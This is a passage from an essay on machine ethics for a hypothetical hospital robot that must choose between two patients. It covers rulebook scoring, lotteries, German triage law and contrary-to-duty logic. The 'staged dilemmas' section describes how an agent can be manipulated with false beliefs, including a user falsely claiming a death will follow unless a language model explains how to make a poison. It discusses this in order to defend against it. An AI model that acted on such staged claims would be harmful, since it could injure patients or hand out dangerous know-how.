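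- If a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision is acceptable, the car keeps its speed.
- If the designer goes by the worst case and accepts a score of up to 200, the car slows gently.
- If no chance of a collision is acceptable and the car must stay centred in its lane, it brakes to a stop.
- If no chance of a collision is acceptable but moving over by a metre is, the car moves over.

Wongpiromsarn also proves that if some option keeps every rule within its threshold, then the best options are exactly the ones that do so. The agent therefore exceeds a threshold only when every option exceeds one, so a designer who uses this method doesn't need to add a separate emergency mode.

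The paper also shows that if another option scores better on one rule than the option the agent chose, the chosen option must have some chance of doing better on a rule that is not lower in rank. There is therefore always a reason to offer when explaining the choice. On the ward, though, the hospital could find such a reason for treating A, treating B or splitting the dose, so having one does not show that the robot chose correctly.

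### Combining the two patients' risks

Suppose the robot treats A's and B's chances of dying as the scores on two equally ranked rules. The other three options all dominate doing nothing, so the rulebook ordering rules it out. The ordering rules out none of those three, because switching from one to another lowers one patient's risk and raises the other's.

To get further, the designer has to merge the two scores into one. Here are three ways to do it.

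| What the robot does | A's risk | B's risk | Sum | Larger risk | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose to A | 0.1 | 1 | **1.1** | 1 | 1.01 |
| Gives the dose to B | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Splits the dose | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | **0.7** | **0.98** |
| Does nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The robot minimizes the sum of the two risks, which is the expected number of deaths, by treating A. Splitting the dose minimizes both the larger risk and the sum of the squared risks.

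A hospital could also give the patients different weights. Let A's risk have weight 1 and B's weight *w*. The totals are then 0.1 + *w* for treating A, 1 + 0.4*w* for treating B and 0.7 + 0.7*w* for splitting. Treating B has a lower total than treating A if *w* is greater than 1.5. Splitting has a lower total than treating A only if *w* is greater than 2, and a lower total than treating B only if *w* is less than 1. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so a designer cannot get the robot to split the dose by adjusting the weights.

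### Why the plain maximum fails

Censi and colleagues allow scores in a rulebook to be merged only if the merged score rises whenever one of the original scores rises and the other stays the same. A sum with positive weights meets this condition, as does a sum of squares, but the maximum does not. Compared with doing nothing, treating A cuts A's risk from 1 to 0.1 and leaves B's at 1, so the maximum stays at 1.

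In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) compare routes using a method based on rulebooks. If the most important rules that two routes break have the same rank, the route with the smaller maximum violation score on those rules is better. If the maximums are equal, the method compares the routes on lower-ranked rules. Xiao and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely because the scores vary continuously.

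The options on the ward tie if the antidote comes as a tablet that the robot can't divide. Each of the three remaining options then leaves at least one patient certain to die, so each has a maximum of 1. The decision passes to the lower tiers. If one of the rules there is to conserve medicine, the robot will keep the tablet and let both patients die.

The designer can easily fix this by adding a hundredth of the sum to the maximum. Treating A then scores 1.011, treating B scores 1.014 and doing nothing scores 1.02. Splitting, where possible, scores 0.714 and is still the best option.

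The maximum also depends on where the scale starts. Strictly speaking, a violation measure for the treatment rule should count only the risk that the full dose would have removed. The chance of death includes other risk, because A still has a score of 0.1 after receiving the full dose. Making this correction subtracts 0.1 from each of A's scores and 0.4 from each of B's. The sums all fall by 0.5, so their order stays the same. The maximum becomes 0.6 for treating A, 0.9 for treating B and 0.6 for splitting, so splitting is no longer better than treating A.

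A designer also needs to check that the planning program and the program that evaluates its plans combine scores the same way. Xiao and colleagues compare routes by their maximum score, but when their controller has to relax some rules, it minimises a weighted sum of squares.

### Thresholds and the choice of measure

A threshold can change the result as much as the combining rule can. Suppose the hospital decides that a risk of up to 0.5 is acceptable for each patient and counts only the excess. Treating A then scores 0 for A and 0.5 for B, for a total of 0.5. Treating B also totals 0.5, but splitting totals only 0.4. Treating A has the lowest total with any threshold below 0.4, and splitting has the lowest with any threshold between 0.4 and 1. Someone who set the threshold to make the robot ignore small risks could therefore change who lives without realising it.

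The worst-case risk measure would also give the robot no reason to prefer treatment to doing nothing. Both patients might die under every option, since even a fully treated A has a 10 percent chance of dying, so all four options would get the worst possible score for both patients.

Splitting the dose is appealing because neither patient faces certain death, but if the two deaths are independent, it leaves a 49 percent chance that both patients die (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 10 percent if A gets the whole dose. It also adds 0.3 expected deaths. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible should use the sum. One that thinks each patient should have some chance can choose a measure that leads to splitting, but it should first look at these figures and compare splitting with a lottery for the whole dose, which also gives each patient a chance.

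### Whether this abandons lexical priority

A critic could object that a designer puts rules in the top tier because nothing should compensate for breaking them. A robot that adds A's risk to B's lets a gain for one patient compensate for a loss to the other. The critic may ask why, if that is acceptable, the robot shouldn't add up everything, including costs and convenience.

Lexical priority, however, means only that following a lower rule can't make up for breaking a higher one. It doesn't cover conflicts between rules of the same rank, so the robot can add the two patients' risks and still refuse to let any saving of time or money count against either. In a top-tier dilemma, the robot also can't avoid the comparison by keeping every rule, because every option breaks at least one.

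The hospital does not need to set an exact exchange rate, either. Treating A is the best of the four options for every *w* below 1.5, so people who disagree about whether B's risk should count slightly more or slightly less than A's can still agree on what the robot should do. They would need a more precise figure only if the options were closer together.

The objection is stronger when the rules differ in kind, as in the machine case. A's risk and B's risk are at least on the same scale, but the designer would have to invent any score for disconnecting a patient. The hospital might do better to rank the two rules for that case.

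Fine-grained measures can also make lexical priority harsher. If the top tier scores risk to the third decimal place, reducing a patient's risk by 0.001 outweighs everything in the tiers below, including serious harm to other people. Wongpiromsarn's thresholds partly remedy this by letting lower-ranked rules affect the choice once the top-tier risks are acceptable. The designer then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision is also a trade-off, but the hospital can discuss it openly beforehand.

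### Counting violations

Some systems count broken rules instead of using numerical measures. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) does this with a short program that compares two actions one priority level at a time, starting with the highest. The better action is the one that breaks fewer rules at the first level where the counts differ. If the counts are the same at every level, the program avoids passing off an arbitrary choice as an ethical one by reporting that the rules do not determine an answer, so that a person can decide or add a rule.

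The count depends on how someone divided up the rules. In the antidote case, it gives the following results.

| What the robot does | One treatment rule for the whole ward | A separate rule for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose to A | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the dose to B | 1 | 1 |
| Splits the dose | 1 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 2 |

With a single rule, all four options tie, so the program can't reject doing nothing. With a rule for each patient, it rejects doing nothing but ranks splitting the dose as equally bad. If someone then added a rule that A must receive the antidote, the robot would treat A merely because two rules protected A.

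In the machine case, leaving A connected breaks the treatment rule once. Moving the machine to B breaks the disconnection rule, and it also breaks the treatment rule if that rule covers taking a treatment away. So the count is one against one or one against two, depending on a detail that whoever wrote the treatment rule may never have considered.

Numerical measures reduce this problem because they reflect how badly each option breaks a rule, and doing nothing is clearly worse than splitting the dose. They don't remove it, because two overlapping rules about the same harm still give that harm double weight in a sum. A designer can test for this by rewording the rules without changing their meaning and checking whether the robot's choice changes.

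Drechsler and Plump's program also shows how a rule's rank can change in a dilemma. It has a "hard" rule against discrimination, which overrides even the protection of life as long as some option complies with it. If every option discriminates, the hard rule can't decide between them, so the program uses its ordinary priorities, which rank non-discrimination below protecting life and avoiding serious harm. That may be a sensible fallback, but the people who approve such a ranking should know that the order changes.

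### Staged dilemmas

If an agent will break a top-tier rule when every option breaks one, people have a reason to make it believe that every option does. In the nuTonomy experiment, researchers got the planning software to plan a collision just by giving it a false belief about two oncoming vehicles. Dennis and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out this kind of manipulation, because ETHAN chooses the best plan according to its beliefs, whoever supplied them.

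On the ward, someone who wanted A off the machine could claim that B will die without it. Suppose A has an even chance of surviving on the machine, B would certainly survive on it, and the hospital counts only deaths. If B's need is real, moving the machine cuts expected deaths from 1.5 to 1. If B is in no danger, moving it raises expected deaths from 0.5 to 1. The possible gain and loss are equal, so the robot should move the machine only if the claim is more likely true than false.

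Past records may not show how likely that is. While the robot refuses ever to disconnect a patient, nobody gains by lying to it about B. Once people learn that the right story will make it disconnect A, false stories will become more common. This is a good argument for keeping some prohibitions absolute, even if that leads to worse outcomes in real emergencies. A language model is especially vulnerable to this kind of lie, because it often has only the user's word that someone will die unless it explains how to make a poison.

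Absolute prohibitions don't prevent staged conflicts, though. If the robot does nothing whenever its top-tier rules conflict, someone who wants B to go untreated only has to invent a conflict. But a lie can do more damage under least violation, because it can also lead the robot to do something its rules forbid, such as disconnecting A.

Drechsler and Plump recommend letting only authenticated people change an agent's priorities and never letting untrusted input alter its rules. Both precautions are sensible, but someone can still stage a dilemma by changing what the agent believes. The robot therefore also needs evidence from a source that the person making the claim doesn't control, such as B's own monitor or a blood test. It should demand stronger evidence before disconnecting A than before choosing who gets the antidote, because a false claim about the machine can lead it to kill a patient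 who was safe, whereas one about the antidote can at worst divert a dose.

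## Breaking ties: lotteries and forbidden grounds

Least violation doesn't always single out one option. Two options can get the same score, or the hospital may have no acceptable way to put them on one scale. The robot then needs another way to choose, but it should not use certain facts that could decide the matter, such as a patient's age.

### Ties and incomparable options

Suppose the dose would cut either patient's risk of death to 0.1. Treating A and treating B would then tie at 1.1 expected deaths. By the small-improvement test, a slight improvement to either option would break this tie, but it would not settle a choice between incomparable options, which the two in the machine case may be.

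A program that treats incomparable options as equal can choose an option that is worse than another available one. Suppose the robot can leave A connected with a painkiller, leave A connected without one, or move the machine. The first option is better than the second, but neither compares with the third. A program that compares two options at a time might toss a coin and replace the first with the third, then toss again and replace the third with the second, leaving A in pain for no reason. Near-ties cause the same problem. If the robot treats totals within 0.05 of each other as equal, 1.10 ties with 1.14 and 1.14 ties with 1.18, so two coin tosses can lead from the best option to one that is clearly worse. The robot should first discard every option that some other option beats, then choose once among the rest.

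A lottery suits a tie better than an incomparable pair. In the tie above, a coin toss gives each patient a 0.55 risk of death and does not raise the expected number of deaths. In the machine case, a coin toss would give A an even chance of losing the machine, and A could object that nobody had shown B's claim to be as strong.

### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek makes the most radical case for drawing lots. He returns to Foot's example of a scarce drug that can save either one person or five. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an equal chance, even if the choice were between one person and fifty.

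Taurek's argument starts from a case in which the one person, David, owns the drug. David may use it to save his own life without wronging anyone. Taurek then claims that if David may prefer his own survival, a friend who owns the drug may prefer it too. But a duty to save the five would not disappear just because the owner liked David. Taurek concludes that there was never such a duty, so an owner who knows none of the six has no reason to favour either side.

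Taurek also rejects the reply that five deaths are worse than one. David could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, so nobody would suffer five times David's loss. Taurek thinks that adding up the losses treats people like valuable objects to be saved from a burning house.

The weakest step in Taurek's argument is from what David may do to what his friend may do for him. People may often favour themselves when a bystander may not favour them. Taurek denies this, and accepts that if someone may keep their own arm rather than save a stranger's life, a third party may also save the arm and let the stranger die. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the step.

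Even if Taurek is right, a hospital differs from a private owner. Taurek discusses a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either a large group from the north of a volcanic island or a few people from the south. The ship belongs to all the islanders, so the captain should follow whatever policy they could all have accepted beforehand. If nobody knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all accept saving the larger group, because that would give each person the best chance of being rescued.

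The same reasoning supports treating A. Someone equally likely to be A or B has a 0.55 risk of death if the robot always treats A, and a 0.625 risk if it tosses a coin. But Taurek adds that the agreement no longer holds if a minority already live in the south and know they will always be outnumbered. On the ward, B's worse odds might come from a chronic illness. People with that illness would know in advance that they would usually be in B's place, so they would have little reason to accept the policy.

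### Broome's account of fairness

John Broome defends lotteries without denying that numbers matter. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) argues that utilitarianism cannot properly explain when people should be chosen at random, and turns to fairness. On his developed view, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, one will get it and the other won't, so some unfairness is inevitable. A lottery reduces the unfairness by giving each an equal chance, which he calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

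Fairness in this sense can't be the only consideration. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness is perfect if all the candidates get the same amount, even nothing. Locking the antidote in a cupboard would then be perfectly fair to A and B, though both would die. So fairness has to be weighed against the good that a choice does, and it can be outweighed. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that a coin toss is the only fair procedure in Foot's example, but that one should save the five anyway.

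Weighted lotteries are a compromise. A common design gives each person one lot, so a group of five wins against one person five times out of six. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends the approach against critics who would simply save the larger group. But weighted lotteries do not always favour large groups. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe a rescuer who can save either a group of 500 people or one of 500 separate pairs. If all 1,500 people have claims of equal weight, the group of 500 wins only a third of the time.

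A lottery's design matters more when people belong to several groups. Suppose 1,000 people are divided into two halves, and a rescuer can save either half or any two people. The philosopher Jens Timmermann's lottery draws one person, then another who can be saved along with the first, and so on. It saves one of the halves about 50 percent of the time. A more complicated design by Gerard Vong does so about 67 percent of the time, but this falls to 25 percent if the small groups contain three people instead of two. Tank and colleagues conclude that no simple minimum standard for such lotteries works. They suggest comparing designs by the expected number of people saved, as a share of the largest number who could be saved together.

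### Weighting the draw between A and B

In the original antidote case, A and B have different odds, so the hospital would have to choose the weights. Let *q* be the chance that A gets the dose. A's risk of death is then 1 − 0.9*q* and B's is 0.4 + 0.6*q*, so the expected number of deaths is 1.4 − 0.3*q*.

| Policy | A's risk | B's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the dose | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
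| Lottery with *q* = 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Lottery with *q* = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Lottery with *q* = 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.22 |
| Treat A for certain | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Each of these weights has a rationale. A *q* of 0.4 gives both patients the same risk of death, and 0.5 gives them the same chance of the dose. A *q* of 0.6 makes their chances proportional to how much the dose would help them, since it cuts A's risk of death by 0.9 and B's by 0.6. In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2004) connects proposals by Broome and the philosopher Frances Kamm for handling unequal claims with two formulas, one that adds the square roots of people's utilities and one that multiplies the utilities. If a patient's utility is their chance of survival, the first gives a *q* of 0.6 and the second gives 0.5. Segal prefers the first as a compromise between efficiency and justice.

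The lottery with equal risks is better for both patients than splitting the dose, because each has a 0.64 risk of death instead of 0.7. A hospital that wanted to split the dose to give both patients the same chance should prefer this lottery, although it gives up the 9 percent chance that both survive. Some people may also care that each patient receives something. *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby 2014) argues that the fairness of a lottery should count only after fairness in the outcome. By that standard, two half doses are fairer than any draw, but the hospital would have to tell both patients that it had raised their risk for the sake of fairness.

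Compared with treating A for certain, the same lottery lowers B's risk by 0.36 and raises A's by 0.54. Someone who counts total deaths will object that the lottery leads to one more death in every five or six such cases. A defender of the lottery can answer that treating A for certain leaves B with no chance, and that A's better odds are a matter of luck. Taurek would add that B would lose as much by dying as A would.

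Another problem with equalising the risks is that it favours the patient whom the dose helps less. In *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines*, Saunders (2018) discusses proposals to give everyone an equal chance of a vaccine or an equal chance of surviving, and warns that strict equality can lead to much worse results. Suppose the antidote would cut B's risk only from 1 to 0.95. To equalise the risks, the robot would have to give B the dose about 95 percent of the time, and expected deaths would rise to 1.9. A hospital that wants a lottery should therefore choose equal chances of the dose, or chances in proportion to the benefit.

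### When there is a reason to choose

Critics of lotteries object that a coin toss leaves to chance a decision that reasons could settle. If A's better odds are a good reason to treat A, a draw will still sometimes select someone else. The objection doesn't apply when the options tie exactly, but near-ties are more common. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor suggests that a coin toss may be the right way to choose between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, because giving everyone an equal chance can matter more than one additional life.

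To build this into a robot, the hospital has to say how large a difference it will ignore. On average, an even draw between two options loses half the difference between them, compared with picking the better one. That loss is half a life in Lawlor's example and 0.15 lives in the antidote case. Lawlor's draw still looks easier to defend, because half a life is a tiny share of a million, while 0.15 is a sixth of the 0.9 lives that treating A would save. The hospital should therefore probably set the difference it ignores as a share of the lives the best option would save.

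A deeper objection is that nobody has a duty to draw lots even in an exact tie. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning imagines a rescuer who can save either you or one other person, and who will either hold a fair lottery or save whoever's name they wrote down earlier. If you have no idea whose name it is, your prospects are the same either way, so you have no reason to pay for the lottery. The chance that a lottery provides is therefore not an extra benefit that could partly satisfy your claim. Henning compares giving people such a chance to handing everyone a can opener when there is only one can of food. Henning thinks the rescuer may hold a lottery or just pick someone.

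This seems right about a single rescue by a person, but a robot can't just pick someone. Its programmer has to give it a procedure, and if that isn't random, it will be something like "take the first patient on the list". Anyone who knows the order of the list will then know who will be chosen. Saunders argues in *The Equality of Lotteries* that a lottery keeps unjust influences out of a choice between equal claims, and that this can be a reason to prefer a deliberate draw to a "natural" lottery such as order of arrival. But a draw does not remove every bias. Al Hashmi denies in *Lotteries and Immigration* that lotteries are an ideal way to make immigrant selection unbiased. On the ward, a biased estimate of B's chances could keep B out of the draw altogether.

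### Personal features in unavoidable accidents

According to iMOVE Australia, Germany's 2017 Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident. The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. These last two positions look inconsistent, but Taurek's captain example suggests a way to reconcile them, because everyone has reason to accept a program that lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger.

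According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the commission's report helped lead to Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving. The act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. As passed, the section requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The German traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon reports that a law of May 12, 2026 amended the accompanying ordinance, so manufacturers should check whether section 1e has changed too.

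The rule on personal characteristics excludes some reasons for choosing whom to endanger but supplies no others. If a car must endanger either a child or an adult, it may not use their ages to decide which way to steer. Choosing by lottery would comply with the rule. So would braking in a straight line, as long as the programmer did not choose that response because of who it would usually hit.

A car could also break the rule indirectly. An older pedestrian is more likely than a younger one to die in a collision at the same speed, so a program that minimised expected deaths would steer towards the younger person whenever it could tell them apart. It would be using age even if its code never mentioned age. A measure based on the force of the impact avoids this, because it gives the same score whoever the car hits.

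### Triage law in Germany

Doctors can't ignore a patient's physical condition in this way, because it determines whether treatment will work. Triage rules therefore have to separate the medical use of a fact from its other uses. On December 16, 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that lawmakers must prevent people from being disadvantaged in triage because of a disability. Dederer (2021), in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, argued that such a rule would make sense only as part of a general triage law.

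Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act, which also contained the ban on ex-post triage. The section applied when an infectious disease made intensive care scarce. Doctors could choose between patients only by their current and short-term chances of survival. They could not consider disability, age, frailty, quality of life or longer-term life expectancy as such. Other illnesses counted only if they substantially reduced the patient's short-term chance of surviving the current one.

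The statute would not have covered an antidote, but its test is a natural one for the ward robot to use. The test would favour A, whose chance of survival with the dose is 0.9, over B, whose chance is 0.6. If B's odds were worse because of a disability, B would lose because of the disability's medical effects, which the statute allowed, rather than the disability itself. That distinction may not reassure people with disabilities, especially if doctors tend to underestimate their chances. An even draw would protect them better because it ignores the odds, but it would add 0.15 expected deaths in this case.

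Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the statute, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared section 5c void on September 23, 2025 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the Court held that the federal government lacked the power to make these rules because they dealt with the consequences of a pandemic rather than with fighting it. The law firm Heuking adds in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) that such limits on doctors' freedom may be permissible in principle.

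The 2025 decision removed the statute, but the constitution still forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the states are now responsible for triage rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform protection. A company that sells ward robots across Germany should therefore keep the list of forbidden grounds separate from the rest of the program, so that each hospital can match it to its state's law.

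### Drawing lots by machine

If the hospital chooses a lottery, the robot needs a source of random numbers that nobody on the ward can predict or influence. A common programming error is to start the random number generator from the same value whenever the machine restarts, so the first draw after each restart always comes out the same way, perhaps in favour of whoever is first on the list. Starting it from the clock time is little better, because someone who knew how the program worked could time the request to get the result they wanted.

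The robot should also keep a record that lets others check the draw. Before it draws, it should log who is eligible, what chance each patient has and why the options count as tied. Afterwards, it should log the number it drew and the result. Without the first entry, nobody could rule out that someone changed the patients' chances after the draw to fit the result.

The first draw has to be final unless new facts emerge. Henning points out that a lottery gives someone a 50 percent chance only if people treat the result as binding. If A's family could demand one new draw after losing, A's chance would rise from 50 to 75 percent. There is good reason to cancel the result if a blood test shows that the antidote can't help the winner, but not if a relative merely protests.

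A tie-breaker that seems harmless in one case becomes a policy when many robots use it. Suppose a thousand robots settle ties by treating the patient whose surname comes first in the alphabet. Surnames vary with ethnic origin, so some groups would lose more often than others, even though no programmer meant to favour anyone. Breaking ties by order of arrival would favour people who live near a hospital or own a car.

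Repeated fair draws can still treat one person badly. If two patients compete every day for one place on a dialysis machine, and each day's draw is independent, a given patient has a one in eight chance of going without treatment for three days in a row. The hospital may want to give priority to whoever lost the day before. It should also look at who loses over a year, including the patients whose odds kept them out of the draw. If people with one chronic illness nearly always lose, they are in the position of Taurek's southern islanders, and the hospital should ask whether they could ever have accepted the policy.

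## Moral residue: what is owed after the choice

Whether the robot scores its options or draws lots, one patient may go without the antidote. Suppose it treats A, nobody finds a second dose, and B dies. Even if the robot followed the hospital's policy exactly, most people would say that someone owes B's family something. Philosophers call what remains after such a choice moral residue. It includes feelings such as guilt and regret, and duties to explain, apologise or compensate. Some think it proves that moral dilemmas are real. It also matters to designers, because the robot needs instructions for what to do after breaking a rule.

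### The argument from guilt

Bernard Williams in 1965 and Ruth Marcus in 1980 gave the best-known versions of the argument. Applied to Sartre's young man, it runs as follows:

1. If he joins the resistance, it will be fitting for him to feel guilty about leaving his mother.
2. If he stays with her, it will be fitting for him to feel guilty about not fighting.
3. Guilt is fitting only if the person has done something wrong.
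4. So he does something wrong whichever he chooses.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A feeling is fitting if it matches the situation, as fear does when there is real danger. So the first two premises mean that his guilt would be fitting, not only that he would feel it.

McConnell and Earl Conee object that regret would be just as fitting as guilt. Regret is fitting after any serious loss, even an unavoidable one that is nobody's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg to save his life and has too little anaesthetic. She will rightly regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Unlike regret, guilt and remorse include the belief that one has done wrong. Anyone who simply assumes that the young man should feel guilt is therefore assuming that he does wrong either way, which is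 what the argument was supposed to prove.

The strength of the feeling can't show whether it is regret or remorse, because regret can be just as intense. Sophie's case gives believers in dilemmas better support, since many people would think something was wrong with a mother who felt no guilt after such a choice. But Greenspan finds it implausible that Marcus's doctor, who can treat only one of two patients, is guilty whatever happens. The antidote case is much more like the doctor's than like Sophie's.

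Other critics reject the third premise. In an example from McConnell's later work, Bill is driving carefully through a village when a boy on a sled shoots out of a side street and dies under the car. Bill could not have seen him coming, yet he feels guilty, and it would be strange if he said calmly that he had nothing to apologise for. This shows that blameless people understandably feel guilt, but it is less clear that the guilt is fitting, and a friend might reasonably suggest therapy. Some psychologists think that such feelings are automatic reactions to breaking a norm, whether or not the person had good reason to break it. If so, guilt is poor evidence of having done wrong.

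The objection is more convincing for apology and compensation. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they promised. In Simon Blackburn's example, a coach rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for a team but should still encourage Belinda and offer her some tips. Sayre-McCord therefore holds that a duty to apologise or compensate does not establish a dilemma unless it reflects grounds for blame or guilt.

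Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, agrees that the argument fails but thinks that neither side explains why people reproach themselves. Critics of the argument often point to the good that self-reproach does. For example, a physician troubled by too many hard decisions about dying patients may campaign for better palliative care. That is a reason to welcome the physician's feelings, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Believers in dilemmas have a different problem, because someone who learns that every option was wrong might just feel relieved that they could not have done better. Cholbi's own explanation is that conscientious people deliberate on the assumption that there is a right answer, and a very hard case makes them fear falling short of that ideal.

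A few philosophers doubt that there is anything to explain. *How Should One Feel?* (2002) argues that a truly admirable person would not have such painful feelings after a dilemma. Fives (2024) makes the narrower objection that Williams needs a further argument to show why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

The argument from guilt therefore doesn't prove that dilemmas are real. But Ross's and Blackburn's examples show that a person who has done nothing wrong can still owe something to whoever lost out. So the hospital can work out what it owes B's family before anyone settles whether the robot's choice was wrong.

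### Good agents in tragic dilemmas

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse distinguishes making the right decision from acting rightly, though the two usually go together. Walzer's politician, who orders the torture of a rebel leader to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings, may have made the decision a virtuous person would make, but Hursthouse still won't call the act right. In her view, a right act is one a person can take pride in, and even a virtuous person cannot emerge from a tragic dilemma with an "unmarred" life. A virtuous person is blameless, because the choice was forced, and acts with pain rather than with the indifference of a callous person.

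In *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?*, Liezl van Zyl disputes Hursthouse's view that the politician's act is too terrible to be right but still not wrong. If the politician is blameless and the act is not wrong, it is hard to say what makes the act too terrible to be right. Hursthouse answers partly that it is the sort of thing vicious people do, but her own test asks what a virtuous person would do in these circumstances. If the politician has instead broken an absolute prohibition, the act is wrong, which Hursthouse denies. Van Zyl concludes that the politician can act well even if the act fills him with sorrow and ruins his life.

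Van Zyl's position is tidier, but Hursthouse's distinction is useful in an incident report, where "Did the robot follow the policy?" and "What happened to B?" need separate answers. If the form has only one box, a reviewer may tick "policy followed" and close the case without recording what happened to B.

Lisa Tessman goes further than Hursthouse in thinking that people in such cases do fail morally. In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (2017), an interview for the Blog of the APA, she explains that the requirement that loses out stays in effect. The usual objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. In *Moral Failure* (2016), she replies to critics by rejecting "ought implies can". She also denies that moral requirements must form a system without conflicts in order to have authority, and criticises theorists who offer only guidance about what to do. Such guidance can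 establish that the robot should treat A, but it leaves out the failure towards B.

However, unavoidable failure need not call for guilt. According to Binghamton University, where Tessman teaches, she thinks people typically respond to impossible requirements with guilt, but that this guilt is inappropriate. Someone who agrees can believe in dilemmas without relying on the argument from guilt.

### Chisholm's puzzle

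"If you break your promise, apologise" is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because someone has broken another. Software needs such rules because, as *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) points out, agents in many applications can violate their norms, and the system then has to specify a corrective action. They are surprisingly hard to write in standard deontic logic. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* puts into symbols:

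1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O*g*.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(*g* → *t*).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬*g* → O¬*t*.
4. He doesn't go: ¬*g*.

All four could easily be true together. But lines 1 and 2 imply O*t*, so Jones ought to tell them, and lines 3 and 4 imply O¬*t*, so he ought not to. In standard deontic logic this is a contradiction, even though Jones faces no dilemma and could have gone.

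The same thing happens on the ward. Let *b* again stand for giving B the full dose, and *r* for "the robot reports that B went without". The robot ought to treat B (O*b*), and it ought to be that if it treats B, it doesn't report a failure (O(*b* → ¬*r*)). If it doesn't treat B, it ought to report one (¬*b* → O*r*). Once the robot has treated A instead of B, it can derive both that it ought to report the failure and that it ought not to.

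Dropping deontic consistency to allow for dilemmas, as a designer might, doesn't solve this problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that the false conflict remains and makes everything obligatory, a result known as deontic explosion. The logic also implies that the robot ought to treat B *and* report that B went without, which logicians call the "pragmatic oddity".

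Rewriting the third sentence as O(¬*b* → *r*) removes the contradiction, but the new sentence is too weak. It already follows from O*b*, just as an obligation to mail a letter or burn it follows from an obligation to mail it. O(¬*b* → ¬*r*) follows from O*b* in the same way, so the rewritten rule doesn't distinguish a robot that ought to report a failure from one that ought to hide it.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a better solution in 2002. They write the reporting rule as O(*r*/¬*b*), which means that the robot ought to report whenever it is fixed that B goes untreated. They also distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the robot ought to treat B and have nothing to report, but once it is fixed that B will go untreated, its actual obligation is to report. The two obligations no longer contradict each other, and the log can show that the robot fell short of the ideal.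 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the duty to treat B and the duty to report look like ordinary obligations in force at different times, rather than two kinds of "ought".

On the ward, timing mostly resolves the puzzle, because the robot ought to try to treat B until it is too late and then ought to report. But timing doesn't resolve every version. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) mentions a well-known example about dogs and warning signs, in which neither obligation precedes the other in time. Similarly, a ward cabinet ought to contain no expired drugs, but if it does, they ought to have a warning label, and both rules apply at once. The paper's solution is to write obligations as constraints that other rules can pre-empt.

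*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead requires the obligations that the program derives from its rules to be consistent with the facts. In its example, a manager ought to review a budget and then submit it for approval, but ought not to submit it without a review. If the manager doesn't review it, the duty not to submit it should hold. A designer who filters obligations this way should make sure that the robot logs any breach before the filtering. Otherwise the broken obligation, which no longer fits the facts, may disappear from the robot's records.

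Jones has a follow-up duty only because he stayed at home. The robot will have one whatever it does, because each of its options breaks the strict treatment rule for at least one patient. The hospital can therefore prepare the follow-up for both outcomes before the robot starts work.

### What follows for A, B and the ward

These duties should depend on a patient's loss, not on whether the robot broke a rule. Under the disjunctive rule, a robot that treats A breaks no rule, so a duty that begins "if you have broken the treatment rule" would not apply, and B's family might hear nothing. A duty that begins "if a patient needed a treatment that you held and did not get it" applies under either rule. People who disagree about whether the robot did wrong can also accept this wording, since Ross's promise-breaker owes something whether or not breaking the promise was wrong.

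| What remains to do | When it starts | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Look for another dose and call for other care for B | At once | The robot |
| Record the options, the estimates and the choice | At the choice | The robot |
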